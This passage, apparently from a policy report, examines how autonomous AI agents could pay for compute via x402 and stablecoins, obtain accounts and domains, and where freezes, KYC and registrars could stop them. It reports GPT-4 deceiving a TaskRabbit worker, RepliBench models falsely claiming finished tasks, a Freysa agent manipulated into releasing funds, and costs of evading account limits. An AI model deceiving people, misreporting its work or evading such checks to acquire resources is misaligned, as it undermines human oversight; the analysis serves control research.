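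To make a payment, the holder uses the secret key to sign a message stating the amount and recipient. The computers that maintain the blockchain, a public record of every transaction, check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money. They can't tell whether a person or a program signed. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) considers this essential for agents, which have no government identification to show a bank but can generate a key as soon as they start running.

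A program can create a thousand wallets as easily as one, so a limit on how much each wallet can hold would achieve very little. With a limit of $10,000, an agent with 100 wallets could hold $1 million. Qu and colleagues add that a blockchain's rules provide no way to disable a wallet. However, the issuer of a token may be able to disable the tokens in it.

### How software pays with x402

Paid web services usually ask customers to open an account and enter card details. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, introduced x402 in May 2025 to let software pay for each request instead. According to Cloudflare's *x402*, clients can pay "without accounts, sessions, or API keys". The name comes from the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used.

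Suppose an agent is buying a company report that costs one cent. It requests the report much as a browser requests a page. The server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts. The agent signs a payment authorisation and resends the request with it attached.

Coinbase's *How x402 works* describes the next steps, which involve a facilitator, a company that processes x402 payments for sellers. The server sends the facilitator a request to verify the payment, and the facilitator checks the agent's signature and balance. The server then prepares the report and sends a settlement request. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. The token moves from the agent's wallet to the seller's, and the server sends the report.

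The facilitator can't change the amount or the recipient, because the agent's signature covers both. But the signature doesn't cover the item being bought, and the server may do the work before the payment is final. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that dishonest buyers could exploit both weaknesses to get services they had not paid for.

x402 doesn't impose a monthly budget. Under AP2, the company that holds the user's payment details checks each purchase against a signed limit. An agent that pays from its own wallet can spend everything in it, unless the deployer has added a limit that the agent can't remove. The payments are also irreversible, so a cheated customer can't ask a card company for the money back. Customers' complaints to card companies are one of the ways in which banks learn about dishonest sellers.

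### How much money moves through x402

Companies that promote x402 often cite the number of payments. Around April 2026, Coinbase reported 165 million payments, about 69,000 active agents and $50 million in total value, according to TFTC, a bitcoin news site. Independent researchers have since found that most of the payments are poor evidence of how much agents buy.

The most thorough count is in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase runs. The researchers grouped wallets that had the same unusual source of funds or suspiciously similar addresses, then checked whether money ever left each group. In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or another wallet in a group that money never left. Another 64% were between wallets in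 a group that some money did leave. The remaining 15% went to a recipient outside any group the researchers could identify.

Three wallets accounted for a fifth of all the payments. They paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. Because facilitators pay the transaction fees, an operator can generate millions of payments at almost no cost to itself. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $355,600, or a quarter of a cent each.

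According to the study, at most $20.3 million of the total could be independent trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue. At the median rental price used earlier, $20.3 million would have rented about 770 H100s for the 280 days of the study, and $187,861 would have rented about seven. That range is too wide to establish the market's size, but it rules out the headline figure.

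In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs tried to separate payments by agents from payments by other software. He started with $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains. He then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025, looked like the work of agents. For 2026, Hodge attributes only $5,000 to $11,000 a month to agents, enough to rent two to four H100s.

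These estimates depend on how Hodge recognises an agent. He assumes that an agent makes payments of varying size, while a simple script pays the same price each time. An agent that bought the same data every hour would count as a script, so the true share could be higher. He acknowledges this, and blockchain data can't resolve it, because an agent and a script leave the same record.

Visa paid for a third count and carried it out with the data company Artemis. It found $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments up to April 2026, after excluding test payments and obvious self-dealing. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give an average of about 14 cents. It may have meant a typical payment, since a few large ones can raise the average considerably. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a later total from the same partners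 and adds that about 4,000 wallets accounted for 90% of the spending.

The market has also shrunk. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that adjusted volume has fallen 77% from its early peak of $5.15 million in November 2025. Much of the early surge in payments came from people buying a novelty token called PING. But people now seem to create more wallets specifically for x402. In late 2025, the median wallet made its first x402 payment 73 days after it first received money. By the third quarter of 2026, the gap was 18 minutes, according to figures from the analysis company Chainalysis in wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*.

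None of these counts includes an agent that pays its monthly hosting bill with an ordinary stablecoin transfer, which looks like any other customer's payment on the blockchain. The x402 figures are therefore good evidence that agents buy few small web services through x402, but weak evidence about whether they rent machines with cryptocurrency.

### One dollar from the customer to the GPU

Suppose a customer pays an agent one dollar in USDC, the stablecoin issued by the American company Circle, and the agent spends it on computing power. At the median rental price, a dollar buys about two hours on an RTX 4090 or 15 minutes on an H100. The table shows who could stop the money at each step.

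| Stage | Who could refuse | Main legal duties in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer buys USDC | The exchange | Identify the customer, watch the account and follow the travel rule |
| The token moves between wallets | Circle, which can freeze it | Obey sanctions and valid freezing orders |
| The agent holds the token | A wallet company, if it controls the key; otherwise nobody | A company that controls the key has much the same duties as an exchange; one that only writes wallet software generally does not |
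| The agent pays through x402 | The facilitator | Obey sanctions; other duties may depend on whether it ever controls the money |
| The seller provides the GPU | The rental company | Obey sanctions; usually no general duty to identify customers |
| The seller exchanges USDC for dollars | The exchange and the seller's bank | Identify the seller and watch its account |

The strictest checks happen where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money. The exchange where the customer buys USDC knows the customer, and the exchange where the GPU seller converts its income knows the seller, but neither has to know anything about the agent that makes the payment. If the customer already has USDC and the seller pays some of its own bills in USDC, the same USDC may circulate for a long time without reaching an exchange. But electricity companies and chip makers generally want ordinary money, so most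 sellers must convert some of their income.

An exchange's records can still help an investigator. Ling and colleagues traced the first money in the three self-paying wallets to two exchanges, Binance and Gate, which should know who withdrew it. If an agent's first money came from one of its customers instead, the same search would lead to that customer.

Ling and colleagues describe companies that hold the wallet keys for their users' agents and fund all the wallets from a single account. Such a company can stop an agent's spending much as a bank can. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can use a self-custodied wallet instead, as long as the deployer gives it the key or lets it create one.

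The facilitator looks like a promising control point because so few companies run one. On Base, the largest handled 64% of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted. It could refuse to process payments from a particular wallet, but the agent could look for sellers that used another facilitator, or send tokens directly to a willing seller. A refusal by the token's issuer is much harder to get around. Circle itself runs two x402 facilitators, so the company that processes a payment may also be able to freeze the money.

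Controls built around large payments work badly here. As Hodge points out, agents' payments are too small to reach nearly any value threshold, but numerous enough to exceed nearly every threshold for the number of payments. The freelance agent from the earlier example could in theory spend its $3,422 a month in 342,200 one-cent payments, a number that would look alarming even if the agent was doing nothing wrong.

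### The travel rule and self-custodied wallets

The Financial Action Task Force's travel rule applies to exchanges and other companies that transfer cryptocurrency for customers. The sender's company has to obtain the names and account details of the sender and the recipient and pass them to the recipient's company. The Task Force allows lighter requirements for transfers below $1,000 or €1,000, and the US rule starts at $3,000. By June 2025, 99 jurisdictions had passed or were passing laws to apply the travel rule, according to the Task Force's annual review.

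The rule is designed for payments with a company at each end. When a customer withdraws money to a self-custodied wallet, the exchange has no company to send the information to, so the Task Force's guidance is that it should collect the details from its own customer. A payment from one self-custodied wallet to another involves no such company and generally falls outside the rule. An agent could therefore receive money from a customer's wallet and pay a GPU seller's wallet without the rule applying to either payment.

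The European Union has stricter rules. Its Transfer of Funds Regulation has applied the travel rule to cryptocurrency companies since December 2024, with no minimum amount. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-custodied wallet, the company must also assess whether the customer owns or controls that wallet. The customer can often prove this by signing a message with the wallet's key. But an agent with the key can sign too, so the proof links the wallet to a customer's account without showing whether a person or an agent makes the decisions.

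The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires cryptocurrency companies that serve EU customers to be authorised. The last transition period for existing exchanges ended on 1 July 2026. The issuer of a stablecoin tied to a single official currency must be a bank or an authorised electronic money institution. From July 2027, a separate regulation will ban cryptocurrency companies in the EU from keeping anonymous accounts or handling coins designed to hide transactions. MiCA doesn't require people to get permission to create their own wallets.

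American law also regulates holders less strictly than businesses. Allen and colleagues cite 2013 guidance from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, under which "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency count as money transmitters but "users" do not. A deployer whose agent spends its own earnings on servers would probably be a user, though the guidance predates agents of this kind.

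The main US law on stablecoins is the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It takes effect on 18 January 2027 or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first. The Act treats licensed stablecoin issuers as financial institutions for anti-money-laundering purposes. They must identify their own customers, report suspicious activity and be technically able to freeze or destroy tokens when lawfully ordered to.

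Regulators had until July 2026 to write the implementing rules. An early proposal, from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in December 2025, covered how the banks it supervises could apply to issue stablecoins. The Treasury must write the rules on money laundering and sanctions, which matter more for agents. How closely an issuer must monitor tokens after selling them is especially important, because an agent will usually get its tokens from someone else and never become the issuer's customer.

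The Act mostly does not regulate self-custody. Its restrictions on who may issue and offer stablecoins don't apply to transactions that individuals make through wallets they control themselves, and it doesn't treat developers of such wallets as service providers. It has no specific provision for software that holds a wallet's key, and a court might have to decide whether an agent's payment counts as a transaction by an individual.

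The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a broader cryptocurrency bill, stalled in the Senate on 15 September 2026. PYMNTS's *Stablecoins Court CFOs as Crypto Loses Washington* describes stablecoins as cryptocurrency's only regulated product after that failure. The description is fair in that stablecoins have their own federal statute, but American exchanges already had to identify customers and report suspicious activity.

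### Tokens that an issuer can freeze

A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain that records how many tokens each address owns. The programs for USDC and Tether's USDT, the largest stablecoin, include a blocklist. When the issuer adds an address to the list, the program stops moving tokens out of it. An agent using that address still has its secret key but can no longer use it to move those tokens. USDC's program also blocks incoming tokens, while USDT's still allows them. Tether can also destroy the tokens at a blocked address and issue new ones to a victim of theft.

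In February 2026, Tether told Reuters that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its tokens over suspected links to crime, most of it since 2023. AMLBot, a company that sells blockchain compliance tools, counted about $3.3 billion that Tether froze at 7,268 addresses from 2023 to 2025, and $109 million that Circle, the other main issuer, froze at 372. Tether often freezes tokens when the police ask, while Circle generally waits for a court order or a sanctions listing.

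Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 payments by value used USDC, so its American issuer, Circle, could in principle freeze almost all the money that agents hold for x402 purchases. In practice, Circle freezes much less than its main competitor does. The GENIUS Act requires a freezing order to identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and to be open to appeal, so a regulator could not simply order Circle to freeze every wallet that belonged to an agent.

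A freeze may also come too late. On some blockchains, Tether's procedure had two steps, and anyone watching the blockchain could see the first. AMLBot found a case where the second step came 44 minutes later, and estimated in 2025 that owners had moved about $78 million out of targeted addresses during such gaps. Software can react to the first step in seconds. Investigators also have to find the right addresses before the issuer can act, which may take far longer than the freeze itself.

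Wallets that share a controller are easier to link when the controller is careless. The 112 busiest wallets made just over half the x402 payments on Base, but when Ling and colleagues linked wallets to their operators, they found that three operators were behind half the payments. One of them had sent identical sums of $40 or $50 to 337 wallets, which then made more than 31 million payments. This is good evidence that investigators can use a public blockchain to identify one controller behind many accounts, which banks and cloud companies struggle to do across separate private records.

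But these operators had little apparent reason to hide, and a deployer who wanted to hide could avoid such an obvious pattern. Ling and colleagues also warn that an honest company that funds its customers' agents from one account produces much the same pattern. An issuer that froze every group of wallets with a common source of money would harm that company's customers. The pattern could reasonably be grounds for requesting identification, as with suspicious rentals of computing power.

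An issuer could go further and let tokens move only between approved addresses. That would make the stablecoin much like a bank account and make it possible to set a limit for each identified owner. It would also exclude many people who use stablecoins because they have no good bank. In a March 2026 report on stablecoins and self-custodied wallets, the Financial Action Task Force listed such controls among measures governments and issuers could consider.

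Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them in a self-custodied wallet. An exchange can still refuse coins from a suspicious address. Holding them is also riskier for an agent because their prices can fall. If an agent kept a month's running costs, $3,422, in bitcoin and the price fell by 20%, it would have $2,738 left, enough for 24 days. Nearly all the sellers in the x402 catalogue that Hodge examined ask for USDC, so an agent that saves in bitcoin has to exchange it before buying from them.

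### Agents that hold their own keys

Most deployers can take back an agent's money because they can read its secret key. A few developers have tried to give up that power by running the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that, as Allen and colleagues explain, can hide a program's data even from the machine's owner. The environment can also produce a certificate that shows outsiders which program is running. If the agent creates its key inside the protected area and the program never reveals it, the developer can't simply copy the key.

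In October 2024, the AI company Nous Research and developers connected with Flashbots, an Ethereum research organisation, gave an agent called tee_hee_he its own wallet and social media account. The protected software changed the account's password so that its makers could not log in, and was due to return control to them after a set time. The experiment showed that developers can lock themselves out of an agent's accounts. However, the makers had opened the account and arranged the server themselves, so the agent did not have to find or pay for a machine.

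Spore.fun, an experiment that Qu and colleagues also mention, went further. Phala, a protected-computing company, launched it in 2024 as an environment where agents would compete and reproduce. Each agent was meant to issue its own novelty token, and those that raised enough money could create successors. The agents ran on Phala's computing network, and the money came mainly from token speculators. The project therefore tested whether agents could attract token buyers more than whether they could sell useful work.

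In Freysa, another 2024 experiment, developers told an agent never to release a prize fund, then charged people for each attempt to persuade it. After 481 failed attempts, someone convinced the agent that an incoming payment required it to approve a transfer, and won about $47,000. If no human can overrule an agent, nobody can block a transfer it has been tricked into approving.

In all three cases, other people supplied the computers. Protected hardware can hide a secret from the machine's owner, but the owner can still switch the machine off. If the only copy of the key is on that machine, shutting it down also makes the money inaccessible. A developer can keep a backup on other protected machines, but those machines need owners too. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining the two technologies, and say researchers still need to work out which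 of these threats are realistic.

### How many sellers would have to refuse

Xu argues that agents with wallets no longer need people to open bank accounts, sign contracts or process payments. In his proposed system, GPU owners list their machines on a blockchain, agents bid for them, and a program releases the payment when the work is done. Qu and colleagues argue more narrowly that wallets reduce an agent's reliance on any single institution.

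The opposing argument is that an agent has to buy computing power from somebody who owns a machine, and that person has an address, an electricity bill and usually a bank account. Xu's system would automate the sale, but a government could still require the owners to check their customers. His substitute for legal penalties is also weak. He wants bad behaviour to permanently damage an agent's reputation, but an agent that can create a new key in a second can use it to escape a bad reputation, although it would lose any good one too.

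Both sides can be right, depending on how much computing power is available without checks. A simple upper limit on an agent's size is:

servers the agent can rent ≤ share of capacity available without checks × total servers for rent

The table uses an illustrative total of 100,000 eight-H100 servers for rent worldwide. It assumes that an agent starts with one server and can afford to double its number of servers every month, and that no other customer wants the unchecked machines.

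| Share of capacity available for cryptocurrency without checks | Servers available to the agent | Months of doubling to fill them | Copies at 50 per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 13 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 7 | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3 | 500 |

Preventing such agents from existing would require that no computing capacity be available without customer checks. Keeping each agent below 100 servers would require sellers with about 99.9% of the capacity to check their customers and enforce a limit. If the share of capacity available without checks fell from 10% to 1%, an agent would grow just as fast at first, but it would run out of machines about three months sooner and reach only a tenth of the size. The sellers' capacity matters, not their number, because one large data centre that doesn't check its customers could have more capacity than hundreds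 of small ones that do.

The checks could be more effective than the table suggests if avoiding them raises an agent's rent. The freelance agent in the earlier example would make no profit if its rent rose by just over 20%. If sellers that skipped checks charged that much more, the agent could not grow, even if those sellers had plenty of machines. A rule that covered only the largest companies would not have this effect, because they are rarely the cheapest sellers.

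Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the unchecked share. A seller that accepts cryptocurrency may still ask for identification, so a list of companies that take it would overstate the problem. The x402 catalogue is also a poor guide to capacity. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 offers on Base but only 811 separate payment addresses, 249 of which had ever earned at least $10. Researchers could get a better estimate by trying to rent data-centre GPUs from many sellers with a new wallet and no documents, and recording how many machines each seller was willing to supply.

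Governments can also restrict how sellers get paid. In July 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company that it accused of serving ransomware gangs, and listed one of its cryptocurrency addresses. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers that follow US sanctions then had to refuse transactions with that address. Such sanctions resemble the campaign against the spammers' banks, and they could make stablecoins less useful to hosts that knowingly serve criminals. They would be much harder to justify against a host whose only fault was renting servers to a lawful agent without asking who owned it.

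## Online accounts, phone numbers and domain names

An agent that has paid for a machine still has to find work, and most online work goes through websites run by others. The freelance agent in the earlier example would need at least an email address, a marketplace account and a way to collect its pay. Companies check new users mainly to keep out spam and fraud. Some email users a link, while others compare a live image of the user's face with their passport photo.

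### What each step of a sign-up form establishes

Companies usually require more checks for more valuable accounts. An email service may require only a phone number, while a marketplace that pays its users may also require identity documents.

| Step | What the applicant does | What the check was meant to prove | What passing establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Opens a link or copies a code from a message | The applicant gave a working address | Somebody, or some program, can read that inbox |
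| Phone | Copies a code from a text message | A human is setting up the account | The applicant could receive one message at that number |
| CAPTCHA | Solves a puzzle, or lets the website analyse how they use the page | A human is at the keyboard | Somebody, or some program, solved the puzzle |
| Payment card | Enters card details that the issuer approves | The applicant can pay, and a bank knows them | The card works, though it may belong to somebody else |
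| Document and selfie | Photographs an identity document and their own face | A particular real person is applying | The document looked genuine and the face matched it at that moment |

The email check is the weakest, because reading a message and following a link are ordinary tasks for an agent. CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to tell computers and humans apart, but people have long solved them for money. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites earlier research that found prices as low as $1 per thousand puzzles.

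*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, reports that most platforms rely on a code sent by text message to verify accounts. How well this works depends on where the phone number comes from. The researchers' attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with numbers from one large vendor and over 90% of the time with numbers from another, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Much of the difference came from the type of number, since many platforms now block virtual ones.

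The failure rate of document and selfie checks is harder to measure. A company can count the forgeries it catches, but an applicant who fools the checks looks like any other customer, at least until something goes wrong. Measuring failures therefore requires a test in which the researchers know which applicants are false.

Companies usually run all five checks when the account opens. A person who passes them can give the password to an agent an hour later, and the company's records will still show a verified human.

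### How agents performed on RepliBench

*RepliBench*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in April 2025, tested whether agents could get through some of these checks by themselves. The benchmark is designed to measure the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, grouped into four domains.

| Domain | Example of a task | Results in 2025 |
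|---|---|---|
| Obtaining model weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Models struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Sign up for a cloud account, including simulated email and text-message checks | Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, but failed the identity check |
| Replicating onto new machines | Set up a working copy that can then copy itself again | Models struggled to build reliable copies from scratch |
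| Persistence | Keep access to a network of machines | Models struggled to keep access |

The institute ran the tests in a closed environment and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud companies. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when the institute counted only the hardest versions.

Those scores use a measure called pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

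pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model that succeeds on only about 6.7% of attempts has a pass@10 of 50%, meaning a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That may be good enough for a task an agent can repeat without penalty, such as setting up software on its own machine, but it is much less useful on a real sign-up page. The Cambridge researchers note that some platforms ban a network address after a failed registration, so an agent might not get ten attempts.

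The identity task required a model to produce a selfie and a matching false document that would pass a simple simulated KYC check. Every model failed, and many of the documents were crude. The institute concluded that models would face significant barriers to using traditional financial services without human help. But it expected scores on this task to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out after the test.

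Agents may be more capable than some of the other failures suggest. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not attempted. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. A deployer could retrain an open-weight model to refuse less often (see the earlier discussion of safety training). An agent running on an open-weight model can also skip the first domain, since the weights are already public.

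The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were still better at the early stages of obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies of themselves and keeping them running. The institute had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

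The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and a real agent would have to complete several in a row undetected, so a 60% score doesn't mean an agent would succeed in 60% of attempts to replicate. If it needed four steps and had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Retrying would raise that figure, and a real security team would lower it. The institute treats failure as more informative than success, because an agent that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail in practice.

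The combined score also doesn't show how models now perform on the identity check, and the institute doesn't appear to have published a newer result. The failure in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind proprietary ones on general capability tests. If the same gap applied here, open models would have matched the summer 2025 results by about spring 2026, although the institute suspects the gap is wider on long tasks.

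### What a fake account costs

An agent that can't pass a verification check may be able to pay someone who can. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks daily prices for text-message verifications, which vendors sell to people who want to register fake accounts. It covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. Of the 17 vendors identified, the index concentrates on the ten with the most web traffic and uses prices from four of them at any one time.

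The table gives University of Cambridge figures for average prices in the year to July 2025. Country figures are averaged across platforms, and platform figures across countries.

| Country or platform | Price of one verification | Cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $493 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $324 |
| United States | $0.26 | $26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $8 |
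| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $102 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $89 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | $12 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn | $0.11 | $11 |
| X and Instagram | $0.10 | $10 |
| Shopify and Grindr | $0.08 | $8 |

A working account can cost more than this because some verifications fail. If a vendor charged $0.26 for every attempt, a success would cost about $0.29 at a 90% success rate and $1.24 at 21%. The platform may also close the account soon afterwards or require documents in addition to a phone number. The prices therefore cover only getting past one check, rather than obtaining a marketplace account that can receive money.

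The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. A verification in Japan costs about 19 times as much as one in the US, which suggests that governments can make phone numbers much more expensive for people who want thousands of them. But a country's rules raise the price only for users who need a number from that country. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections, and most readers will not know where the account was registered. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see the phone number, so a foreign one is more noticeable. Before national elections, prices rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram.

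Bans on the vendors have so far been similarly limited by geography. After Russia prohibited people from registering accounts for others, vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers from September 2025, but some kept operating from Russia and selling numbers from other countries. In April 2025, the UK passed a law against "SIM farms", which hold large banks of SIM cards for this trade. The university suggests using the index to measure the law's effect once it is in force.

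An agent that offers freelance work would usually do better with one lasting account than with many cheap ones. A new account has no reviews, and the earlier results suggest that agents already have trouble keeping clients. If the platform closes an established account, the agent could lose a reputation that took months to build, even if a new account costs only a few cents. An agent sending spam can rely on cheap accounts because each one only has to last long enough to send some messages.

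### Hiring a person to pass the check

An agent can also hire a human for the parts of a job it can't do. In a 2023 safety test, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 ask a worker on TaskRabbit, an errand marketplace, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker helped.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, advertises itself as a place where agents can hire people directly. Software can search for workers, post a task and arrange payment through the site without anyone opening a web page. Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 public listings that month and found that 99 of them, about a third, had come through these software connections. Eight listings were for creating accounts on other services, with a median offer of $13 per worker.

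Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a human may be responsible for a listing posted by software. Several accounts posted repeatedly within seconds or minutes, and some gave an address where a program could collect the results. This is good evidence of automation, but an ordinary script could have done it without an AI agent. The two researchers worked independently, and their preprint gives two totals for applications that differ by about 21,000, so its more detailed figures deserve little weight.

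*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a later snapshot, from 31 May 2026. Removing advertisements and other irrelevant posts left 779 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. The sites labelled 72 of these (9%) as coming from an agent or bot, and those 72 used only 20 different names. Over half of the 779 had already been cancelled. Two rival sites had one listing between them at the time.

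The labels probably undercount agents. In the February data, the site labeled 300 of 303 posters as human, including everyone who had posted through software. Even allowing for that, the two studies suggest a small market in which people often hire other people. Neither study has data on whether workers completed the tasks and were paid, apart from one trial application that nobody accepted.

YeckehZaare was mainly interested in what workers have to reveal. He found that 30.9% of listings required proof of the worker's identity, and 24.4% required the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account. Some requesters may simply have wanted evidence that the right person had done a legitimate task, so the 24.4% is not a measure of how many listings were for fake accounts. But workers on the site regularly see requests to use their own names and accounts, so a harmful request might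 not seem unusual.

A human worker who agrees to open an account for an agent passes every check in the sign-up table, much as someone who lends their name to a hidden deployer can pass a bank's check. The worker's phone number, card, passport and face are all genuine, so better forgery detection can't solve the problem. A personhood credential, a proposed way to prove that someone is human without revealing their name, would have the same weakness if its holder agreed to share it.

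Hiring people creates problems for the agent, though. The worker is the registered owner of the account and may be able to reset the password, take the money or tell the company what happened. Police can also question the worker, who might be the only human link investigators can find if the agent has no operator.

Platforms could make this harder by repeating the live check at unpredictable times or before large withdrawals. The worker would then have to stay available, and the agent would have to keep paying. At $13 a month, an account would cost $156 a year instead of $13 once. Honest users would have to repeat the check too, and some would miss it because they were ill, travelling or unable to use a camera. YeckehZaare also found that 19.4% of listings required work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion, so requesters already look for people who will stay involved.

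### How a price weakens a limit

If nobody could obtain a second account, a limit on each account would also be a limit on each controller. If a second account is for sale, the controller can buy a higher limit. The approximate cost is:

cost of avoiding the limit ≈ (total wanted ÷ limit per account) × price of an account

If a company limits each account to $500 of spending a month, a controller who wants to spend $50,000 in a month needs 100 accounts. The table uses the prices above and the $150 that a RentAHuman listing offered for each verified account on a financial platform.

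| How the controller gets accounts | Price per account | Cost of 100 accounts | Cost as a share of one month's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| US phone verification | $0.26 | $26 | 0.05% |
| Japanese phone verification | $4.93 | $493 | 1% |
| Person hired to create an account | $13 | $1,300 | 2.6% |
| Person hired to open a verified financial account | $150 | $15,000 | 30% |

The last two prices are offers in advertisements, and workers might want more for the legal risk. The phone prices assume that a phone number is the only check. Even so, the difference between $26 and $15,000 shows how much a limit's effectiveness depends on the check behind it. A limit on accounts that need only a US phone number would hardly restrain a controller with money. Getting around the limit would be a substantial expense if each account needed a verified person, at least in the first month.

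The price matters more when each account is worth less. If an account made only $5 of profit a month, it would take almost three months to recover the $13 spent on a worker, but less than two days to recover the $0.26 spent on a verification. A company could therefore give new accounts very small limits and raise them slowly. An agent would have to wait before each account became useful, and would lose more when the company closed one. New human users would also have to wait.

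A check that requires a distinct human also limits growth in a way that price alone doesn't. Vendors can stock millions of phone verifications, but an agent that wants 10,000 separately verified people has to recruit 10,000 people. That would be difficult to do quickly, and difficult to keep secret because any of them might tell someone. This advantage disappears if a company lets one person open many accounts, or if different companies don't notice that they have verified the same person.

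A deployer who operates openly has less reason to split accounts, because they can often get a higher limit by asking. Many companies give businesses larger allowances once they have identified the owner.

### Accounts that agents open with permission

Some companies now want agents to open accounts, provided an identified customer has authorised them. In April 2026, Cloudflare, which provides website hosting and other internet services, announced that an agent could create an account, start a paid subscription, buy a domain name and put a website online for its user (Cloudflare, 2026). Cloudflare designed the system with the payment company Stripe.

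The user first signs in to Stripe. The agent then chooses the services it needs from a catalogue. If it chooses one from Cloudflare, Stripe confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare, which automatically creates an account if none exists for the user's email address. If the user already has a Cloudflare account, they have to grant the agent access to it. Cloudflare then issues a credential that lets the agent use the account.

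A human must accept Cloudflare's terms of service. If the user's Stripe account has no payment method, the agent prompts them to add one. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never receives the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

This moves the identity check from the new account to the user's existing one. An agent working for an honest user no longer has to imitate a human on a sign-up page, and the provider knows whom to contact if something goes wrong. But how much the provider knows about the user depends on how carefully the company that holds the existing account checked them. Cloudflare says that any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's role, and a signed-in user could be anything from a verified business to someone with an unverified email address.

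These limits add up across providers, as they do across several AP2 mandates. An agent that used ten providers could spend $1,000 a month, and the user can raise the limit. Stripe is still in a useful position because it can see purchases made for the same user from several providers.

### Who can suspend a domain name

An agent that sells under its own name may also need a domain name, such as example.com, so that people can find its website and send it email. Each ending has a registry, the organisation that maintains the official list of names with that ending, and Verisign runs the one for .com. The public buys names from registrars, which enter them in the registry, or from resellers, which work through a registrar.

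A registrar or registry can put a domain name on hold, which removes it from the list that computers use to find websites. A court with authority over either company can order it to do this. Visitors then can't reach the website through that name, and email sent to it stops arriving. The server keeps running, so suspending the name doesn't stop the agent. It mainly hurts an agent whose customers have no other way to find it.

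For common endings such as .com and .org, registrars must follow rules set by ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names. A registrar must collect the registrant's name, postal address, email address and phone number, and check that they are in the right format. If it doesn't also get a reply through the email address or phone number within 15 days, it must verify the details manually or suspend the name. A reply shows that the registrant can be reached but not that they are human, since an agent that can read its own email could send it.

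Registrants who deliberately give false details can lose their domain names. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars to act when they have good evidence that someone is using a domain name for phishing, malware or certain other technical abuse. An agent that does lawful work and gives accurate contact details would give a registrar no reason to act under either rule.

Article 28 of the EU's NIS2 directive goes somewhat further, requiring member states to make registries and registrars keep accurate registration data, including the registrant's name, email address and phone number, and publish their procedures for verifying it. Registries and registrars must also reply within 72 hours to justified requests for the data from people with a legitimate reason to have it. The directive doesn't require a document check, so the strength of the verification depends on national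 law and the companies' own procedures. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and many missed the deadline.

### What happened when registrars acted against spam

Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, studied two attempts to stop spammers from using domain names. They combined registration records with collections of spam to see when spammers bought names and when they used them.

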